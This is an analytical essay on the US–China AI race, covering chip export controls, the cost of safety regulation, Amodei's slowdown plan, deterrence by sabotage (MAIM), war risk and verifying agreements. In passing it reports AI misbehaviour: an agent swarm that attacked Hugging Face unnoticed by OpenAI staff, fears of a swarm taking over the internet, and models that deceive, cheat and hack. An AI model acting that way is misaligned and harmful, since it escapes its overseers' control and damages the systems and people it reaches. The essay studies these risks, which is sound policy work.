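The best Chinese models seem to be months behind the best American ones, but the American advantage in computing power is much larger. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the gap between models at "several months or more" across tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a similar judgement made by Fortune that September. Fortune also cited data from the measurement platform Larridin showing that Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks.

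The United States had ten times as much computing power as China in November 2025, and the ratio was growing, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Kumari reports a White House figure that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. China makes very few advanced chips of its own. An analysis that Anthropic used in a policy paper projects that Huawei will provide 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

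Alexander thought a tenfold advantage in computing power amounted to a lead of one to two years. That is reasonable if companies keep increasing the computing power they use for their best models. If it grows fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about 20 months. But Chinese models don't appear to be 20 months behind.

One explanation is that a country's best model uses only part of its total computing power. Companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and a Chinese developer can concentrate what it has on one large training run. Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent American ones in foreign data centres, and train their models on the outputs of American models. In July 2026 Anthropic warned that this last method was rapidly closing the gap (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for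 extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, but the claim could still be true.

The measured gap also depends on the test. An average score makes the gap look small if both countries' models can do the easier tasks, even if only the American models can do the tasks that would speed up AI research. The best measure for the safety argument would be how long China would take to reach AGI if American progress stopped, but none of these figures measures that.

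It seems fair to assume an American lead of six months to a year, though it could well be shorter or longer. That would be enough time to investigate one worrying system carefully, but hardly enough to invent and test a new alignment method.

### Export controls

Restricting China's access to chips could widen the lead without hurrying American developers, as in the last row of the first table. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who spoke for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, said that of the factors the United States can control, access to chips and chipmaking tools affects the gap most.

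The evidence that controls have worked is mixed. In early 2025, just after DeepSeek had surprised American investors with a strong model, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) treated the idea that controls would hold back Chinese chipmaking and widen the lead as an untested assumption of American policy. But Amodei told ChinaTalk that he thought DeepSeek's success made the controls even more important, because one Chinese company could now build models at or near the frontier, as three to five American companies already could.

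Export controls aren't the only cause of China's chip shortage. Chan also blames a lack of money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Part of the tenfold gap would probably exist even if Nvidia could sell China any of its chips.

Alexander used projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to estimate the effect of loosening the controls. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that ratio to 10, and the direct chip sales then under discussion would cut it to about 2. If the computing power used for the best models grows fourfold a year, going from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would shorten the American lead by about 14 months.

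In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, list the conditions as independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half of domestic sales. The formal rule of January 2026 also requires exporters to identify remote users of the chips in certain countries, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026).

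Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but Beijing planned to approve purchases only in exceptional cases. So for much of the year, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep these chips out of China. The projected loss of the American lead depends on sales that seem to have barely begun.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from renting remote access to advanced American chips. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect the American lead. The rule is too recent to have shown any effect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, describes a choice between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and expects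 policy to fall somewhere in between.

How much stricter controls would widen the lead in models depends on why Chinese models are so close now. If Anthropic is right that smuggling, renting and copying are the main reasons, stopping these could extend the lead from months to a year or more. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly through their own research, as Graylin thinks, the gain would be smaller.

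### What would safety rules cost?

Many opponents of AI regulation say it would let China win the race. Alexander estimated that the main rules under discussion in 2025 would cost the United States only 1–2%.

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mostly require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most about 0.1% to that cost.

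People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that 2% taken out, a United States that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could train one 9.8 times larger. At fourfold growth a year, it would lose about five days of its lead.

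Even if Alexander's figure is ten times too low, these rules would reduce the American lead much less than large chip sales to China would. But he reached the figure by treating delay as a financial cost, relying on a few unnamed people. A company with a large budget can easily pay for tests, but money can't make up for a month spent waiting for the results. If a rule stopped the company from using each new model in its own research until outsiders had finished testing it, the company could lose far more than five days, especially now that AI does much of that research.

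The proposals have also expanded in scope. In June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported. How much this would reduce the American lead depends on how often the agency used this power. If it held back the leading American models for six months, most of the lead could disappear.

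Alexander also suggests that safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. Better security protects models from Chinese spies as well as from rogue AI, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. His estimate that the rules would shorten the lead by only a few days is a good reason for supporters of racing to accept modest rules. It doesn't support a long pause, because such a short delay can't provide many months for safety research.

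### Amodei's plan to slow down

In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to gain the upper hand in AI as quickly as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still wants them to stay ahead, but he would now give up some of their lead to improve safety.

He gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a badly aligned swarm of agents could do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet by infecting computers and controlling them together.

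He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment in that year's models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though he notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

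Amodei argues that China limits the second step, because Chinese projects could overtake American companies that slow down by more than their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that these projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided a disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. That description of American companies is generous, given that the Hugging Face attack partly prompted the essay it appears in.

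The plan also has a problem with timing. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the present lead is probably shorter than that, and he wouldn't want to use all of it. He hopes to widen it with tighter chip controls and better security at AI companies. Kumari reports that he expects these measures to work over the next three to five years, but the swarm he fears could arrive within a year. So for the next year or so, a slowdown as long as he wants would need China's cooperation, which he considers the hardest part of the plan to achieve.

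In reply, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead. They may disagree mainly about how long a slowdown would last and how far behind China is. If China is nine months behind, a two-year slowdown would let it catch up, but a three-month one would not.

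*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argued that the company winning the race shouldn't decide its pace. Anthropic, the company in the lead, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had two profitable quarters. A shared limit on the pace of development could help it keep its lead, so Karpf's objection is a good argument for a government setting the limit.

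Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator in China, objected that Amodei wanted to restrict a country whose cooperation he would eventually need. Amodei can answer that he wants the restrictions because he can't count on China's cooperation.

### Does a big lead help or hinder a deal?

A larger lead should make the follower more willing to make a deal and the leader less willing. Suppose that a race carries a 30% risk of takeover, and that each country values its own AGI at 1, its rival's at 0.2, and a takeover at 0. Suppose also that an agreement to develop AGI slowly and share the benefits is worth 0.6 to each. If both are equally likely to win, racing is worth 0.42 to each, so both prefer the agreement. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.20 to China but 0.64 to the United States, so the United States would reject the agreement. With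 these values, it would reject the agreement whenever its chance of winning is above about 82%.

The United States could still offer an unequal deal, worth 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to China, and both would gain. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal of this kind. But Mateusz points out that a lead short of dominance may strengthen a country's bargaining position without letting it dictate terms. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

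The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that deals are easier between equals. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. By then both also had satellites that could count missile silos, so parity may not explain the agreement.

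A follower may also react to a growing lead by trying harder. Alexander considers whether China would move making its own chips from its fifth priority to its first if the American lead became too great. He thinks keeping the lead small now in the hope of a larger one later is too clever. He adds that anyone who accepts the case for doing so can't then object to safety rules on the grounds that they shrink the lead. Bauschard fears that China's leaders would see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that they were running out of time to act, and that they might act while they still could.

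How much a larger American lead would frighten Chinese leaders depends on what they think AGI can do. Alexander says most Chinese decision-makers don't believe in superintelligence, so they are fairly relaxed about their models being a year or two behind. If they came to believe in it, the same gap would frighten them much more, but so would the possibility of losing control of AI themselves.

Amodei's essay gives them reasons for both fears. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci suggests talking less about the Chinese threat and more about what both countries stand to lose. He cites a study which found that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a common danger, though it didn't test political leaders. But better wording wouldn't change the effect of the chip controls. If Washington wants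 a deal as well as a lead, it will probably have to tell Beijing which controls it would relax in return for restraint.

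## Would a race provoke sabotage or war?

People who want the United States to race usually expect the first country with AGI to dominate all the others. If Chinese leaders expect this too, they have a strong reason to launch a preventive attack, using sabotage or force to stop an American project before it succeeds. The attack would have to come early, because a country with a decisive advantage could presumably defeat it.

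Katzke and Futerman think the clearest reason for an attack would be that an American superintelligence could disarm China's nuclear forces. They note that Chinese strategists think stability depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it could attack data centres with hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited. These options might make an attack more likely, because Chinese leaders could expect milder retaliation than after a nuclear strike. In one war game about an AI race, the countries behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of how governments would act, because players in a war game don't risk their own cities.

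Whether an attack makes sense depends on what China thinks would happen otherwise. Let d be the chance, in Chinese eyes, that the United States will dominate China if nobody interferes, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and n the chance that it would cause a nuclear war. Suppose China values the present balance of power at 0.9, American dominance at 0.2 and nuclear war at 0. Waiting is then worth 0.9 − 0.7d, and attacking is worth

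(1 − n) × (0.9 − 0.7d(1 − s)).

The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war at which attacking would still be better than waiting.

| Chance of American dominance if China waits | Attack has a 50% chance of preventing it | Attack has a 10% chance of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 19% |
| 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% |

A government might accept a very large risk if it were convinced that it was about to lose everything, but it would accept very little if it doubted the claims about AGI's power. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, so a false belief that it could disarm them might be enough to start a war.

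### Three ways to race without provoking an attack

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a significant risk of war only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if the American project stayed secret, or if China thought it had a good enough chance of winning.

China's leaders may still not understand, since most of the evidence up to 2025 suggested that they doubted AGI was near. Katzke and Futerman think the United States would then have no reason to race, but that doesn't follow. Chinese companies might build AGI to make money while their government paid little attention to its military uses, which would give the United States a reason to hurry without giving China a reason to attack. But the United States can't count on China's leaders staying unaware for long, because the US president keeps saying publicly that whoever wins AI wins.

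The United States probably couldn't hide a large AGI project from China, because it would use too much electricity, too many chips and too many well-known researchers. In 2026 American companies also openly discuss how much AI helps them build its successors. They could still hide how close they are to superintelligence. In July OpenAI's own staff didn't know what their agents were doing during the attack on Hugging Face, so Chinese spies could easily misjudge an American laboratory's progress. Hiding only the progress may be worse than hiding nothing, because a rival that knows about the project but not how far along it is might attack too early.

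The third condition probably comes closest to holding today. If Chinese models are six months to a year behind, Chinese leaders can hope to catch up, or to steal what they can't build. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a race this close leaves no spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would provide that time, but it might also convince China that it was going to lose. Better security at American companies has a similar drawback, because China has more reason to use force if it can't keep pace by stealing American models.

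The list leaves out the possibility that China would like to attack but doesn't dare, or doesn't think an attack would work. As the table shows, this could prevent a war even if none of the three conditions held.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Two months earlier, Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

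They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each superpower threatens to sabotage any project with which the other tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence. It has reason to do so whether the project would succeed or fail, since success could mean domination by the rival and failure could mean an AI takeover that harms everyone. The attacks could escalate in steps:

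1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage its models, training data or chip production.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the early steps to be enough in most cases. They think a state seeking a monopoly would be deterred because it must assume that its rivals will cripple the project before it is finished. The largest data centres are expensive, conspicuous and easy to damage. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to explain in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. If AI development later became less centralised, inspections could help detect dangerous projects.

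Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM strikes before its rival's project succeeds, much as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme. It therefore doesn't matter if the victim can't tell who sabotaged it. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can agree on better ways to check on one another, so it doesn't have to last for generations.

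### Would the threat work?

Critics first object that nobody would know when to attack. Governments can recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem" because each step is too small to justify a war. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adds that AI capabilities are hard to predict and tend to advance together, so a company that is only trying to build a better AI programmer may also build a better AI researcher.

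Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a good threshold, the point at which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human help. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack, without specifying how devastating. Even with that ambiguity, nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

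Vague threats can deter, but it would be hard to tell when research had crossed the threshold. The power grid is either working or not, while research can go from half automated to fully automated without any single event that outsiders would notice. Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may already be in its early stages, because AI engineers now rely so much on coding agents. If so, the world has moved some way towards the proposed threshold without a clear moment for a rival to object. Abecassis thinks the threshold is dangerously late in any case, because very little might separate an AI system that writes software from one that designs its own successor.

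A rival also has to see a project to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM assumes. Wildeford and Delaney imagine developers hiding data centres underground or spreading the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be buried easily, and that hiding or protecting them would take time and money that a racing country needs for research. They also say that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

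That reply is fair but incomplete, because a country can hardly attack at the right moment if it can't tell when that is. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Even a well-timed attack might only delay the project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from an earlier copy after rebuilding their data centres or moving the work elsewhere. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Destroying hardware also wouldn't erase what researchers already know. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given system to a third each year, a project that lost 90% of its chips could make up for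 the loss in about two years without replacing them.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised what may be the most damaging objection. A country threatened with sabotage would lose its project by giving it up, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue. If sabotage has an 80% chance of ending a bid for superintelligence, a country that persists still has a 20% chance of success instead of none.

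Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored warnings and minor sabotage, others would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences once it expected such a response. This is a weaker claim than saying the threat would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Still, slowing both countries by a year might be well worth it.

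But an attacker would probably need to threaten more than the project itself to make a rival stop, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, the United States needn't take their threat seriously.

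Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of escalation on the pursuit of superintelligence, which they think other states could reasonably regard as an act of war. They say agreed steps and regular talks would reduce the danger compared with a race where each side improvised. They have a point, because the incentive to attack exists whether or not anyone names it. But the comparison with Iran is misleading, because China, unlike Iran, could answer an American attack with nuclear weapons.

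The critics disagree about what to do instead. MIRI wants earlier thresholds that are easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and reassurance over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

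Protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want them to stay vulnerable. A well-protected American data centre gives China less reason to try a small attack, but it may also look like preparation for a bid to dominate. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese leaders are motivated more by opportunity or by fear.

### Would a faster race be more stable?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks slow progress may be the greater danger. In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate before AGI, when nobody knows what anyone else's systems can do. Similar uncertainty, she writes, led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She argues that moving quickly and fairly openly to AGI would shorten the uncertain period before it.

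She also expects AGI to help governments avoid wars. It could simulate a blockade or sanctions and show leaders how the other side would probably react. If rival governments used compatible simulations, they might at least agree on the likely effects of a move.

This argument relies on some unusual assumptions. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period for a race to shorten. If AGI is only a few years away, racing can save much less time. A race could also make each year more dangerous. A 0.5% yearly risk of war over 20 years adds up to about 10%, and so does a 2% yearly risk over five. Speed therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

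Kreps also assumes that governments and companies could follow one another's progress from published tests, the scale of training and similar signs. She admits that a country sharing this information might lose out to one that didn't, and a race makes countries fear this more. The openness in her plan may do more good than the speed, and countries could be open while going slowly.

The Cold War example doesn't clearly support Kreps either. American satellites had cleared up much of the uncertainty about Soviet missiles by September 1961, but the Cuban missile crisis came a year later. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because both sides now knew how far behind the Soviet Union was. If AGI brings dominance, its arrival could similarly show the loser that it was too late to catch up. Kreps's argument works best if AGI is useful to everyone but gives nobody a decisive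 advantage, and in that case the main reason for racing disappears.

### Nuclear crises

A race could also make war more likely even if no one planned to attack an AI project. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) explain that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was stronger. One might also have secretly hacked the other's forces, leaving the victim to enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

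A race would also speed up military AI, which would leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might then let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they won't, but a country losing ground might be tempted, especially if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", for that situation.

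AI might make calmer decisions than a frightened general. But an enemy could trick it, and it might miss something that people would grasp intuitively. Officials who relied on it too much might not notice such mistakes. AI that seemed able to find submarines or mobile launchers could also make a government quicker to fire in a crisis, even if Fearon is right that countermeasures would protect those weapons.

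These dangers don't depend on AGI giving anyone dominance, so they should worry people who reject that premise. Armies could hurry to automate their weapons even if neither country tried to build AGI, so holding back on AGI would remove only part of the risk.

### How the chance of war affects the choice

The simple model has no war in it so far. Suppose a race has some chance of causing a war as bad as an AI takeover, which the model values at 0, and that holding back has none. If that chance is w, the value of racing falls from 0.84(1 − p) to

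0.84(1 − p)(1 − w).

| Chance that racing causes such a war (w) | Racing is better if q is above, at a 10% takeover risk | At a 30% takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 41% |
| 5% | 25% | 45% |
| 10% | 31% | 49% |
| 20% | 41% | 57% |

If q is 52%, which is an invented estimate, and the risk of takeover is 30%, holding back becomes the better choice once the chance of war passes about 14%. A smaller chance of war can still matter to someone who was close to undecided.

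However, holding back carries this danger too. If the United States stopped and China carried on, the United States would have the same reason to attack Chinese data centres that China has to attack American ones. If the chance of war is 10% with a race and 5% without one, the threshold for q is 45% instead of 49%. As with takeover, the main consideration is how much racing adds to the risk.

Most sabotage would also be far less harmful than a nuclear war. A cyberattack that delayed an American project by three months would cost money, but it might give safety researchers more time, unless the company then rushed to make up the delay. A 30% chance that a race provokes "conflict" may therefore be a much weaker argument against racing than a 10% chance that it provokes nuclear war.

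An estimate of the chance of war should also depend on the estimated value of winning. Anyone who thinks AGI would let its owner dominate the world should expect rivals who share that view to take great risks to prevent it. Someone who expects AGI to bring only a valuable lead can assume a lower chance of war, but also has less to gain from racing.

Past responses to nuclear programmes offer some evidence of how far governments will go to stop a rival. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test, but decided against it. Drawing partly on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Rendall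 and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless, particularly while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction.

This suggests that the chance of a deliberate strike on American data centres is low at present but could rise quickly if Chinese leaders saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, which threatened it with much less than permanent domination. So evidence about what China's leaders believe should change the estimate most, followed by evidence about whether an attack could stop an AI project.

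Taiwan could matter sooner than either. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China already claims the island. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI might prefer blockading Taiwan to bombing data centers in Texas, because it would have other reasons for a blockade and could hope that the United States wouldn't fight.

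## Could a promise not to race be believed?

Threatening to attack a rival's AI project is a dangerous way to make the rival hold back. An agreement would be safer, but neither government would keep one for long unless it believed the other was keeping it too. How sure it must be depends on the payoffs, and the thresholds calculated earlier ranged from about 11% to 72% or even 90%.

### Promises, commitments and verification

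A promise is only a government's statement of what it will do. A president who broke one would lose some credibility, which Katzke and Futerman count as a weak commitment device. A stronger commitment would reduce what a country gains by breaking its word. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing earns a country 1 or 2 points more than holding back, depending on what its rival does. If a country also lost 3 points for racing, it would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment would be strong enough between states that think their survival is at stake.

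Countries can still make breaking such a promise slower and more expensive. If China dismantled a large data centre, or moved its chips to a site that American inspectors could shut down, it would need months or years to start racing again.

Verification can reveal a breach, but it doesn't itself reward restraint or punish racing, so it helps only if the other side finds out early enough to respond. If China discovered a secret American AGI project a year before it was finished, it could restart its own, but finding out after the United States had gained a decisive strategic advantage would be useless. Verification also can't do much for a promise to share the benefits of AGI after winning, because the loser could no longer respond if the winner broke it.

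Checks don't have to catch every breach. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China is holding back, and they have a check that would find a secret Chinese project 62% of the time. If it finds nothing, they should become about 72% sure that China is holding back. To become 90% sure, they would need a check that finds such a project 89% of the time. How sure they need to be depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone, so people who agree about the technology may still disagree about whether verification is good enough.

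### What each government would doubt

Americans would worry that China was racing in secret. The Chinese government can give companies orders that no newspaper will report and no independent court will review. China is also behind, so it could gain a great deal by continuing to work while American companies paused.

Chinese officials would also have reasons to doubt an American promise. An American president can't bind the next one. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Washington might also keep its chip controls during a pause, which would preserve the American lead. And the US government would be making promises about private companies that it doesn't run. OpenAI's staff didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so Washington could hardly have warned Beijing.

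China would find it easier to check on the United States than the United States would to check on China, because Chinese analysts can read American planning permits, company accounts and lawsuits, and American analysts have much less to read about China. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, expect open societies to make arms control agreements with each other more easily, because each can learn a lot about the other without inspections. During the Cold War, Americans thought their openness put them at a disadvantage, so they asked for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. An AI agreement could meet the same difficulty.

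### Why governments refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of cheating can't fully explain why arms control fails, though people usually blame it. A country could prove that it wasn't cheating by letting inspectors see enough, but inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals enough to threaten the country's security, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

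After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office responsible for his personal security. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on captured recordings of his meetings, argue that he had none to hide but feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. American officials never got the reassurance they wanted, which contributed to the 2003 war. If China refused to let inspectors into its data centres, it might be racing, or it might be protecting military systems unrelated to AGI.

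Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in open shipyards, so spies could count them without inspections. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly for fear that they would discover how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

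Coe and Vaynman also give a condition under which a country won't cheat. In each round it can pay a cost k to arm in secret, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, its rival still catches it with probability τ. Let G be what the country gains if it succeeds, and S the most that the agreement can offer it for complying, which it loses if it succeeds or is caught. Leaving out the discount on future rewards, the country keeps the agreement if

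(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.2. The table shows how likely the rival must be to catch a failed attempt.

| Chance that a secret project succeeds in one round | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 90% |

Verification therefore has to be much better if a secret project could reach AGI quickly. People who expect an intelligence explosion have good reason to demand strict checks. But the value of the agreement matters just as much. If S is 6 instead of 3, the last figure in the table falls from 90% to 24%. Governments that think a race would probably end in takeover could accept fairly weak checks, because they would lose so much if the agreement collapsed.

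### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from their civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they learn more secrets in the process when the technology is widely used.

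| | Few other uses | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: countries can choose among many kinds of check | Warships: countries rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: countries accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites: countries almost never agree |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", and they put AI in it. The difference between military and civilian AI systems may lie deep in their code, and a country that let inspectors read that code might reveal the workings of many of its other weapons and products.

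Vaynman and Volpe wrote about military AI in general, whereas an agreement not to race would have to separate permitted from forbidden AI development. Katzke and Futerman agree that controls on all AI would probably fail, but they argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI, and that no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. The project would need the largest data centres, which countries could keep apart from the chips that run their military systems. If this is right, superintelligence is more like long-range missiles than cyber weapons.

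This argument doesn't fit the facts of 2026 well. A data centre that trains a frontier model can run the same model for paying customers a month later. Companies sell their best models and also use them to write code and run experiments for the next generation. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. So a satellite can show that a company has built an enormous data centre, but not whether the company is using the chips inside to serve customers or to develop its next model. Nuclear plants posed the same problem in 1967, when an American official said that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection" (quoted in Vaynman and Volpe).

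Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that laboratories should use most of their computing power to serve customers. This would be hard to verify, because an inspector would have to separate work for customers from work that improves AI, and a customer may be using the model for AI research.

Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, as Katzke and Futerman rightly say, but inspectors would have to examine data centres, chips and code that banks, hospitals and armies already use, along with models that companies spent billions of dollars to train. In both respects AGI currently looks more like nuclear technology with a huge commercial market than like missiles. Inspection isn't hopeless, though, because training a frontier model takes far more equipment than writing a computer virus. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites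 or needed much less computing power.

Governments could make verification easier by choosing a simpler rule than a ban on "superintelligence projects", such as a limit on the number of chips at each site or on the computing power used in a single training run. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that proof that a country is obeying a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. A limit on training runs wouldn't prevent a company from making its existing models much more capable with better software.

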